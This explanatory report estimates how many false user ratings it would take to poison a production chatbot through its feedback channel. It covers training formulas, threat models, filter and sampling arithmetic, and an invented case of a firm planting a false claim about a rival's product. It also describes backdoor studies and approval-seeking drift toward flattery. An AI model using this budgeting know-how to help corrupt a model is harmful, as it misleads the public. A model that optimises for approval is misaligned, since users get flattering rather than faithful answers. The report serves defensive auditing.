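# How many false ratings it would take to corrupt a production chatbot: threat models and attacker budgets

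## How a user's rating becomes training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learned to predict how a passage continues by training on a large amount of text. Companies keep training these models after release, partly on data from their users. A user gives a rating by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or by picking the better of two answers. The feedback channel is the path these ratings take into training. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs feedback to teach its models.

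A rating is false if the user gives it to try to change the model for other people, and honest otherwise. A campaign of false ratings is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting a model by corrupting the data it learns from. The number of ratings a campaign needs depends heavily on how training uses each one.

### From the click to the stored record

When a user clicks a thumbs rating, the conversation can become training data along with the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs click lets the company train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information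 in its training sets. In the Playground, where developers try out its models, OpenAI collects the conversation up to the click, including uploaded files, if the account owner has turned on sharing and the user agrees to share.

For training, the record reduces to a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a rating $f$. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study of attacks through ratings alone, uses this triple to describe the whole channel. The user chooses $x$ and $f$, and the model writes $y$. The prompt can include earlier conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which each record held up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 or 0 for whether the user had put a heart on the answer.

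An answer that nobody reacted to was labeled 0 and used as a negative example, so users who clicked nothing still supplied labels. About 0.1% of the model's messages received a heart, but the Meta team raised hearted messages to 10% of a training set of one million examples, making them about a hundred times as common there as in the traffic. Anyone who estimates an attack from traffic figures alone will miss this kind of adjustment.

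Companies also choose which records to keep. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI capped prompts at 200 per user ID for InstructGPT, an early model, and filtered for prompts with the same long opening. Hired contractors supplied the ratings. Applying such a cap requires knowing which account each record came from, so a company that removes the link between records and users must apply the cap first or keep some other marker of the account.

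### Training through a reward model

Nobody can rate every answer that a chatbot writes during training. The older solution is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people would rate an answer, and then let it do the scoring. Developers usually train it on pairs, because people are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they assign scores, a reason that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives in its account of the method. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

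$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_w) - R_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. $R_\phi$ is the reward model's score for an answer, and $\phi$ is the model's set of adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, used here as the predicted chance that a person would prefer $y_w$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the rated pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other answer's score.

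A thumbs-up on a single answer doesn't provide a pair of answers to compare. Han and colleagues therefore trained their reward model to estimate, for each answer separately, the probability that it would receive a heart. Training pushes the estimate towards 1 if the answer received a heart and towards 0 if it didn't.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

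Production systems mix several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added thumbs data to reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. At Meta, Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Instead of PPO, they used an optimiser that drew four answers at a time and trained on the best one. They left adversarial ratings in the heart data without major filtering and relied on the safety score to contain the damage. That may work well against ratings that reward dangerous answers, but a safety score seems less likely to catch a false rating that favours, for example, a wrong but harmless-looking fact.

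### Training on the ratings directly

The newer route drops the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, puts the difference simply: the developer trains the chatbot itself on the preference data. Two methods matter here, and both rest on one quantity:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

$p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's adjustable numbers. $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this training began. So $r_\theta$ starts at zero and rises or falls as training makes an answer more or less likely.

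Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, comes from Rafailov and colleagues and learns from pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta r_\theta$ in place of the score. The developer sets $\beta > 0$, and a larger value keeps the chatbot closer to the reference model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

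Thumbs fit more naturally into KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for single answers marked good or bad:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_f\big(1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big)\big]$$

The rating $f$ is $+1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a bad one, and $\beta$ now controls how quickly the effect of an example levels off. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the chatbot as a whole has moved from the reference copy. A thumbs-up raises the answer's probability by more than this general drift, and a thumbs-down lowers it. The weight $\lambda_f$ is 1 by default but can differ between good and bad ratings. If bad ratings outnumber good ones ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a weight of 10 to 15 for the good ones. Each thumbs-up, honest or false, then has at least ten times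 the weight of a thumbs-down.

Neither method simply counts votes. Suppose 60% of the ratings on a prompt favour answer A and 40% favour answer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of A over B are about 58 times their starting value, since $(0.6/0.4)^{1/0.1} \approx 58$. A modest majority can therefore shift the odds a great deal, but if the original model was a hundred times likelier to give B than A, it still prefers B after training. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can leave a model preferring the minority's answer in this way, while a KTO update with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's.

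### Why a strong preference leaves little to learn

The effect of a thumbs-up depends on how likely the chatbot already was to give that answer. If it gives answer A to a prompt half the time, a thumbs-up on A can raise the probability from 0.5 to at most 1, which raises $r_\theta$ by $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$. If it already gives A 99% of the time, $r_\theta$ can rise by at most $\log(1/0.99) = 0.01$. Training on the example also changes the model less when the possible rise is smaller.

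Pairs that the model has already learned also have less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin inside the loss, $\beta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The weight is 0.50 when the margin is 0 and 0.018 when it reaches 4. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that in KTO an example has almost no effect once the model has moved very far towards its rating or very far against it. They think this gives some protection against mislabelled data but risks ignoring correct ratings that are hard to learn.

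The useful answers for an attacker to rate are those the chatbot gives often but not always. A rating is wasted on an answer it always gives, and an answer it gives once in a hundred tries takes about a hundred tries to obtain. Hillel and colleagues therefore looked for prompts on which the model's answer varied from one try to the next.

### Measuring whether an attack worked

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of test questions on which the trained model behaves as the attacker wanted. This rate means little without the same measurement for a model trained on no false ratings. In one of Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, such a model already picked the false answer 34% of the time.

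Many published attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd word. This makes backdoors hard to find with ordinary tests. An attacker who wants to mislead the public needs a different attack, because ordinary users will not type the trigger. Results for backdoors therefore do not apply directly to attacks that spread false facts or slanted advice.

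### Two stages or one

When user ratings are used to train a reward model, a false rating can affect the chatbot only through that model. It has to change how the reward model scores answers beyond the ones the attacker rated, because reinforcement learning uses new answers that the attacker can neither choose nor rate. Even an attack that corrupts the reward model as intended can fail at this second stage. The attack works only if the chatbot happens to write the unwanted answer during reinforcement learning, the corrupted reward model scores it highly, and the gain outweighs the other reward signals and the penalty for drift.

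Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how many false ratings it takes to corrupt a reward model and the chatbot trained with it. Their attacker was an annotator trying to plant a backdoor, a trigger that unlocks harmful answers. False ratings on 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at detecting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, which is worse than guessing. The attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data for the backdoor to reach the finished chatbot, and even that assumes the developer reuses the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning. If the developer uses new prompts, the trigger may never appear.

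DPO and KTO train the chatbot directly on the rated answer, changing how likely it is to give that answer, without a separate reward model. The effect still has to spread from the attacker's prompts to the questions other people ask. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors through DPO with as little as 0.5% of the data, against at least 4% for PPO-based methods. Because of this eightfold gap, anyone estimating an attacker's budget should first establish which method the company uses. Companies seldom publish this in as much detail as Meta's researchers did.

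### Three reasons for thinking ratings safe

Hillel and colleagues observe that many people regard training on user ratings as low-risk, and they trace this view to three beliefs.

One reason to expect a few false ratings to do little harm is dilution, meaning that honest ratings far outnumber them. A thousand false ratings among ten million make up 0.01% of the data. This argument assumes that the outcome depends on the poisoned share, which is the false ratings as a fraction of all ratings in the training set. If the poisoned count, the absolute number of false ratings, matters more, then having more honest users protects the chatbot less than it appears to.

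Preference tuning is the general name for training a model towards well-rated answers and away from badly rated ones. Its formulas raise or lower the probability of a whole answer, including any facts in it, so they can affect substance as well as style. Some people believe that preference tuning changes only style, which would limit an attacker to worsening the chatbot's manner. Earlier research found effects mostly on tone, manner and readiness to refuse, with factual knowledge unchanged. Experiments are needed to show whether false ratings change the facts a chatbot gives.

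The last is that users cannot write the answers. A user who can only rate the chatbot's answers has far less power than someone who can add their own text to the training set. But users do write the prompts, which strongly influence the answers. How much of the lost power an attacker can recover by choosing prompts is also an empirical question.

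## Stating what the attacker controls, knows and wants

An estimate of an attacker's budget starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls. The budget is the ratings, accounts, time and money the attacker needs to achieve a stated effect, so an estimate based on a vague threat model isn't useful. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers use the same terms for different things. Some use "poisoning" only for attacks that alter the training data, while others include attacks that change the training procedure. We can learn little from attacks on the training procedure about an attacker who can only rate responses thumbs up or thumbs down.

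### What an outside user controls

An attacker can write the prompt, rate the answer, open several accounts and choose when each account rates. Many chatbots let a user request a second answer to the same prompt, and some occasionally show two answers for the user to choose the better one.

When the chatbot shows two independent answers side by side, the attacker gets a second chance to see the text they want to reward. If the chatbot produces that text with probability $q$ on each try, the chance that exactly one answer contains it is $2q(1-q)$, which is a half when $q = 0.5$ and about 2% when $q = 0.01$. The company decides when to show a pair, so the attacker can't collect comparisons at will. Thumbs ratings waste fewer tries because the attacker can use either outcome. In the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe, the attacker gives a thumbs-up when the false answer appears and a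 thumbs-down when the normal one does.

The attacker's supply of accounts matters if the company limits ratings per account. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) models coordinated voting on systems like X's Community Notes, where users write and vote on corrections to posts, and finds that maintaining accounts costs far more than casting votes. Its attacker uses disposable accounts with no reputation to lose. But Community Notes accepts only accounts with a verified phone number and six months of activity. A similar rule for ratings would require an attacker to spend time as well as money.

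### How far a prompt makes up for not writing the answer

The company controls the rest. Its model writes the answer, and its staff decide which ratings to sample, how to filter them, which training method to use and when to run it. Each training round updates the model once on one batch of collected ratings, and a rating that arrives after a round's cutoff doesn't affect that round.

Rando and Tramèr expected attacks through human feedback to be harder than attacks on training with written example answers, partly because the attacker doesn't control the answers. Their attacker, a paid annotator, still had an advantage over a member of the public. The annotator chose between two answers from a model that had not yet had its safety training, so there were harmful answers to reward. A released chatbot refuses many of the same requests, which leaves a public attacker with no harmful answer to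 reward.

For harmless-looking text the handicap is much smaller, because chatbots follow instructions and the attacker can write the answer into the prompt. Hillel and colleagues gave the model a true statement and a false one in the prompt and told it to pick one at random. GPT-5, which is much stronger than the models they later poisoned, produced the false statement in 43% of tries. A small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, did so in about 47%, and another, Zephyr-7B, included it word for word in 68% of its replies.

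The effect still has to carry over from the attacker's unusual prompt to ordinary questions, and the company's filters may catch that prompt.

### Where NIST's taxonomy places this attacker

The standard classification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models they list four capabilities:

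- control of part of the training data
- query access, meaning the ability to send prompts
- control of outside resources, such as web pages that the model reads while answering
- control of the model itself

A user who gives false ratings has query access and, through the feedback channel, partial control of the training data. The user chooses the prompt and the label but not the answer. This is nearly the opposite of the taxonomy's "label limit", which covers attackers who can insert training examples but can't label them, such as someone who submits a malicious file to a service that does its own labelling. Results for attackers under the label limit therefore don't transfer to ratings. Vassilev and colleagues name training on human feedback as a possible target, since developers may collect feedback from many people, but their index of attacks has no separate entry for ordinary users'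 ratings.

White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what it returns, and gray-box attackers fall in between. An ordinary user starts as a black-box attacker and moves towards gray-box by reading what companies publish about their data and methods. An attacker who lacks these details can waste many ratings. If a company trains on one month's ratings out of every three and the attacker doesn't know which month, two-thirds of the ratings submitted at a steady rate will not be used in training.

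Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. An auditor can likewise estimate one attacker budget for an outsider and another for someone who knows the filters and the cutoff date, such as a former employee. The second budget will be lower, so it is the safer one to plan defences around.

Attackers also differ in how well they can tell whether an attack is working. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, includes a question about what an attacker can observe during training, with options from full access to no feedback. A chatbot user sees nothing during training but can question the new model after its release and look for a change, which gives one noisy reading per training round. A company that retrains often gives attackers more readings and more chances to try again. The real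 poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involved systems that kept updating on new data.

### Five goals with different budgets

To plant a claim about one topic, an attacker only has to outweigh the honest ratings about that topic. Suppose 500 out of a million honest ratings concern a particular product. A thousand false ratings would make up 0.1% of all ratings but two-thirds of those about the product. Vassilev and colleagues report that for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, attacking one subgroup of inputs takes a number of false examples proportional to the size of the subgroup. If chatbots behave the same way, attacking obscure topics takes the fewest false ratings.

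Changing how the chatbot describes a company or a person is a broader task. The description comes up in questions about products, lawsuits, jobs and history, so the false ratings compete with a larger number of honest ones, and no single sentence marks success. Fendley and colleagues separate attacks that insert a fixed output, such as a specific word, from attacks where any output counts if it passes a test, such as containing an insult. Slanting a description is the second kind, and the test has to score a whole set of answers. A chatbot's descriptions already vary in warmth, which helps the attacker because ordinary questions will turn up answers worth rewarding.

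Honest ratings usually do almost nothing to counteract a backdoor, because honest users don't type the trigger. *GREAT* (2025) studies a backdoor that could affect people who don't know about the trigger. The attacker, again an annotator, ties the backdoor to angry language, so that angry users who ask about violence receive harmful answers. Since real users type this kind of trigger, it will also appear in honest ratings, which probably counteract the backdoor more than usual.

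Every conversation reflects the chatbot's general style, such as how long or how flattering its answers are, so all the honest ratings bear on it. An attacker who wants to change that style therefore has to move an average over the whole training set. This is easier if honest users already favour the change. If the attacker wants more flattery and honest users dislike it, the false ratings have to outweigh the honest ones.

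An attacker may also simply want to make the chatbot worse. One way to try this, according to *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025), is to keep giving negative feedback to good answers. This goal probably needs the largest budget. Vassilev and colleagues note that reducing overall performance may require mislabelling a large percentage of the data, and that ordinary performance tests usually reveal such attacks. A company that tests each model before release would probably notice the damage before users did.

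A description of the attacker's goal should also include how long the effect must last. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well an effect survives later changes, including further training on clean data. An attacker who wants a chatbot to keep making a false claim for a year may have to repeat the attack at every training round.

### Who might attempt it

A single user has one account, or a few, and is limited mostly by patience and any cap on ratings. Hillel and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, and their attacks used hundreds of false ratings. At twenty ratings a day, 200 ratings take ten days. A cap of ten per training round would spread them over twenty rounds, and the early ratings might have lost their effect by the end.

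Volunteers can supply many accounts with real histories. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, founded that January, that discusses feeding false information to AI systems. One coordinated effort caused the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The volunteers did this with web posts, and the article gives no sign that they used ratings. But if 1% of such a group gave ten ratings each, a company would receive 4,600 false ratings from 460 genuine accounts. Groups that recruit in public are easier to counter because the company can read their plans too.

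A firm with bought accounts has money and a commercial reason to care how a chatbot describes its client or a rival, but it may not think of itself as an attacker. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poison groups' work is functionally similar to brands' efforts to improve their standing in AI answers. Under the definition used here, whether a rating is false depends on the rater's intent. An employee's thumbs-up on an answer about the company's product is honest if the employee likes the answer, but false if its purpose is to change what other people read.

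A state can spend more and wait longer. It may also have routes the others lack, such as placing someone inside the company or among its paid annotators, and it can publish web pages for models to read. User ratings may not be its cheapest option, so a budget for the feedback channel is an upper limit on what a state would need to spend for the same effect.

### From submitted ratings to training data

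Five quantities connect the threat model to the training set. Two of them are written $f$ and $m$, which stood for a rating and a margin in the training formulas but have new meanings from here on.

- $a$ is the number of false ratings that the attacker submits for one training round.
- $n$ is the number of honest ratings that other users submit for the same round.
- $s$ is the fraction of honest ratings that the company samples into training, after any losses to its filters.
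- $f$ is the chance that a false rating passes the filters, divided by the chance that an honest one does.
- $m$ is the number of ratings that the attacker submits from each account.

Of the honest ratings, $sn$ reach the training set. A false rating reaches it with probability $sf$, so the expected poisoned count is

$$A = sfa$$

The poisoned share is this count divided by everything in the training set:

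$$p = \frac{sfa}{sn + sfa} = \frac{fa}{n + fa}$$

The sampling fraction $s$ affects the poisoned count but not the poisoned share. With a million honest ratings, 2,000 false ones, $s = 0.1$ and $f = 0.5$, the poisoned share is about 0.1% and the poisoned count is 100. If the number of honest ratings doubles and the company still samples a tenth of all ratings, the share falls to 0.05% and the count stays at 100. If the company instead keeps the training set at a fixed size, $s$ falls to 0.05 and the count drops to 50. Whether growth in honest use protects a chatbot therefore depends partly on how the company samples.

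The count is an average, and the actual number will vary by chance. With independent sampling, an expected count of 100 will usually come out between 80 and 120. Filters that remove whole accounts make the number much less predictable, because the attacker then loses ratings $m$ at a time.

$f$ is normally below 1 but can be far above it. Meta's researchers made hearted messages about a hundred times as common in training as in traffic. If $n$ counts every message, including those without hearts, then an attacker who gives only hearts has an $f$ of about 100. If $n$ counts only hearts, $f$ is 1 and $p$ is the poisoned share of the hearts. Either choice works as long as the auditor uses it throughout.

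The attacker needs $\lceil a/m \rceil$ accounts ($a/m$ rounded up to a whole number). *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) uses the same expression to estimate the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. Without a limit on votes per account, one account is enough.

### A threat model for an invented chatbot

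Harbour is an invented general-purpose chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. The table follows *FRAME*, whose questionnaire also covers how thoroughly a company filters its training data and how often it retrains. The number of false ratings is a trial figure that would be adjusted in a later estimate until the attack reaches its goal.

| Item | Entry for Harbour |
|---|---|
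| Training | The company runs KTO directly on thumbs ratings once a quarter |
| Attacker | A marketing firm with bought accounts |
| Goal | Harbour tells people that a rival's water filter failed a safety test |
| Measure of success | The claim appears in at least 30% of answers to 200 plain questions, against less than 1% for a copy trained without false ratings |
| Duration | One quarter, until the next training round |
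| The attacker controls | Prompts, ratings, requests for a second answer, and the number and timing of accounts |
| The company controls | The model that writes the answers, sampling, filters, training method and cutoff date |
| The attacker knows | That Harbour learns from thumbs, but not the filters or the cutoff date |
| Feedback to the attacker | Answers from the new model, once a quarter |
| Honest ratings | $n$ = 2,000,000, of which about 400 concern water filters |
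| Sampling | $s$ = 0.05 |
| Filters | $f$ = 0.5, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1 |
| False ratings | $a$ = 10,000 |
| Accounts | $m$ = 50, so 200 accounts |
| Poisoned share | $p$ = 5,000 / 2,005,000, or about 0.25% |
| Poisoned count | $A$ = 0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 250 |
| Out of scope | Employees, paid annotators and false web pages |

Only about 20 honest ratings on water filters would reach the training set, alongside 250 false ones, so false ratings would be the large majority on that topic despite an overall share of 0.25%. The least certain entry is $f$, because the company can't easily tell how many false ratings its filtering misses. Across the plausible range for $f$, the poisoned count runs from 50 to 500.

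## Counting the honest ratings an attacker must compete with

An attacker competes only with the honest ratings that the chatbot's developer uses in the same training round, and for a narrow goal mostly with those on the same topic. ChatGPT's total usage is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to corrupt. By July 2025, more than 700 million people used it each week and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also gives the figure for weekly users.

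Two products give the quantities $n$ and $s$ from the threat model:

$$n = V \times c \times u \qquad\qquad s = h \times k$$

$V$ is the number of answers the chatbot writes while the company collects ratings for one round. Honest users rate a fraction $c$ of them, which gives $n = cV$ honest ratings. The company's terms let it use a fraction $u$ of these ratings, a fraction $h$ of the usable ones survive quality filtering and deduplication, and the company samples a fraction $k$ of the survivors. A fraction $s = uhk$ of the honest ratings therefore reaches the training set. If a fraction $t$ of the honest ratings concern the attacked topic, then $tn$ ratings on that topic arrive during the round and $stn$ reach the training set.

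### Most answers go unrated

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often developers rated the responses of a coding assistant in Google's internal editor. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), and these ratings occurred in 2% of the conversations. The sample excluded anyone with ten requests or fewer, so we can infer little from it about casual users. Hearts at Meta are rarer still, at 0.1% of messages.

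Users of BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, rated messages far more often. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report ratings on about 4.5% of its messages and in 19% of conversations. An earlier count in the paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) comes to about 7% of turns. People who visit a research demonstration are probably keener to help than people who want an email written, so these rates are best treated as an upper limit for a production chatbot.

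Many users can give ratings at some point even if few messages receive one. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 chatbot users, of whom 400 had given a thumbs rating at some time. Of the 78 who explained why they had not given feedback, 27 hadn't known they could.

OpenAI doesn't publish a click rate for ChatGPT. At a rate between Meta's 0.1% and Google's 0.6%, 2.5 billion messages a day would yield 2.5 to 15 million ratings. The average user sent about 25 messages a week, so they would click once every 7 to 40 weeks. An attacker who gives 20 ratings a day would therefore supply the same number of ratings as roughly 900 to 5,600 average users. A low click rate reduces $n$ and raises the poisoned share. If the company fills a training set of fixed size, a low click rate also raises the number of poisoned ratings in it.

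Some companies may also learn from what users write next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect praise or frustration in developers' follow-up messages and found it in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the click rate. Frustration was about seven times as common as praise. *WildFeedback* (2024) found satisfaction or dissatisfaction expressed in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. A company that trains on such remarks has many more honest signals per round, but an attacker can write remarks too. Remarks are also noisier than clicks. The automatic labels that Nam and colleagues tested agreed with human judges on 75% of a sample.

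Ratings are also unevenly spread over topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified nearly 80% of conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and only a small share as self-expression. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to close a conversation. The products differ, but an auditor who assumes that ratings are proportional to traffic will probably overestimate the number of honest ratings on dry factual questions.

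### Whose ratings the company may use

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts or its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. Consumers can opt out too, but clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a response includes that conversation in training anyway, so opt-outs remove many conversations but few ratings.

Anthropic doesn't train on conversations from its commercial products by default, but it may do so when a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation.

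According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the Keep activity setting controls whether Google saves a user's chats and trains on them. Even with the setting off, when a user sends feedback, Google receives it along with up to the last 24 hours of chats. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning systems.

On these terms $u$ is probably close to 1 for consumer chatbots and lower for products with many business users. Every exclusion raises the poisoned share, because it removes honest ratings while an attacker can use an ordinary consumer account. The poisoned count stays the same unless the company samples more heavily to make up the loss. Google's human review could lower both the share and the count, because a reviewer who reads the conversation may notice a strange prompt, but Google doesn't say how much of the feedback goes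 on to training.

### What filters, duplicates and quotas remove

Even a careful filter can discard many honest ratings, because honest users often disagree with other judges. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers assess messages that BlenderBot's users had rated. The crowdworkers called 90% of the liked messages good, but also about half of the disliked ones. Their overall agreement with users, weighted by how often likes and dislikes occurred, was roughly 70%. In *BlenderBot 3*, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes. A company that kept only the ratings a second judge confirmed might therefore have an $h$ of about 0.7.

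Whether the filter helps depends on $f$, the false ratings' chance of surviving it divided by the honest ratings' chance. If $f$ is below 1, the filter lowers both the number of false ratings and their share of the total. If $f$ is above 1, it still lowers the number but raises the share. A filter for bad behaviour can easily raise the share. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of BlenderBot's conversations as adversarial, mostly because a safety classifier had flagged messages in them. Most people who tease or insult a chatbot aren't trying to change it for others, so their ratings are honest in the sense used here. A filter that drops these ratings reduces what the $n$ honest ratings contribute to training, and it may miss every false rating given in a polite conversation.

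General quality checks have a similar weakness. The crowdworkers judged 82.5% of unrated messages good, compared with 90% of liked ones. Since most answers pass such a check whether or not anyone liked them, it can't easily detect a false thumbs-up.

Removing duplicates usually hurts the attacker more than honest users. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 ratings on 50 prompts and the company keeps one record per prompt. Only 50 false ratings remain, and their share of the total also falls. Popular questions lose honest ratings too, but an obscure topic has few honest duplicates to remove. An auditor should count distinct prompts as well as ratings.

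To combine the stages, suppose Harbour, the invented chatbot, writes 500 million answers a quarter and honest users rate 0.5% of them. The company may use 80% of those ratings, its filters keep 70% of the usable ones, and it samples one in 14 of those that pass. As before, the attacker submits 10,000 false ratings and $f$ is 0.5, so 35% of the false ratings pass the filters.

| Stage | Honest ratings | Honest ratings on water filters | False ratings | Poisoned share |
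|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted during the quarter | 2,500,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.40% |
| Usable under the company's terms | 2,000,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 0.50% |
| After quality filters and removal of duplicates | 1,400,000 | 280 | 3,500 | 0.25% |
| After random sampling | 100,000 | 20 | 250 | 0.25% |

Random sampling, in the last row, reduces the number of ratings without changing the share that are false. Many developers instead balance their data by topic, so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. Suppose Harbour's company sorts the filtered ratings into 100 categories and takes 1,000 from each. The category for household products contains 7,000 honest ratings and the attacker's 3,500, so about 333 of the 1,000 ratings taken from it are false, up from 250 under plain random sampling.

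A smaller attack gains more from balancing. If only 210 false ratings survive filtering, plain sampling selects about 15 of them and the quota selects 29. The quota also caps false ratings about water filters at the category's 1,000 places, however many the attacker submits. Balancing doesn't change the ratio of false to honest ratings on water filters if the company samples at random within the category.

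### Mixing user ratings with other signals

Han and colleagues give the fullest public account of how a company uses ratings from a live chatbot. Their training set held 100,000 heart ratings. At a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages. ChatGPT handled about 100 million messages an hour in mid-2025, so a company with that much traffic must either train on a much larger set or leave most of its ratings unused.

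There is some reason to expect the second. In the Meta team's side experiment on public data, a reward model trained on separately rated answers was 3% less accurate than one trained on pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. A company has good reason to collect that many ratings, but the benefit of tens of millions more is less clear.

A thousand false hearts in Meta's set would have made up about 1% of the hearts and 0.1% of all the examples. For an attack on a factual topic, it also matters how well the honest hearts teach the model to recognize facts. Given a hearted answer and one without a heart, the finished reward model scored the hearted answer higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team considered it useful only for tone and style. In such a system, honest hearts would probably do little to protect a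 true claim, though the same weakness could also keep false hearts from teaching a false one.

Mixing in other scores, as Meta did with helpfulness and safety, reduces the influence of every rating, honest or false, but doesn't change the number or share of false ratings in the data. Meta's weights for helpfulness and safety added up to 1, so a weight of 0.1 on hearts was 9% of the total and a weight of 0.3 was 23%.

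Even the lower weight, 9% of the total, had visible effects. The team tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version without the heart signal received about 1,000 hearts per million messages. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The share of the chatbot's answers containing "bye" rose more sharply, from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart in the training data.

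The other scores probably did little to penalise an unnecessary goodbye. The team wrote that this habit and similar ones put a firm limit on how strongly it would optimise for the heart signal. The average helpfulness score also fell, by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, a trade-off the team thought unavoidable with a fixed amount of optimisation. The protection an auditor should credit to mixing signals therefore depends on whether another signal penalises the particular behaviour the attacker wants. OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy update also combined thumbs data with several other signals, and it still reached users.

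Companies can also mix the data itself, by pooling users' ratings with ratings from paid contractors. This lowers the share of ratings that are false but not their number. If Harbour's company added 400,000 contractors' ratings to its 100,000 honest user ratings, the false share would fall from 0.25% to 0.05%. But unless the contractors rated answers about water filters, that topic would still have 250 false ratings and only 20 honest ones.

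### A range for companies that publish no count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain what they may do with a rated conversation, but none publishes how many user ratings go into a training round. For a large general-purpose chatbot, a reasonable working assumption is 100,000 to 10 million honest ratings per round after all the reductions. The lower figure matches the number of hearts in Meta's training set. A service with ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would collect the upper figure in at most four days at the click rates assumed above, so that figure could be too low for a company that trains on everything it collects over several months.

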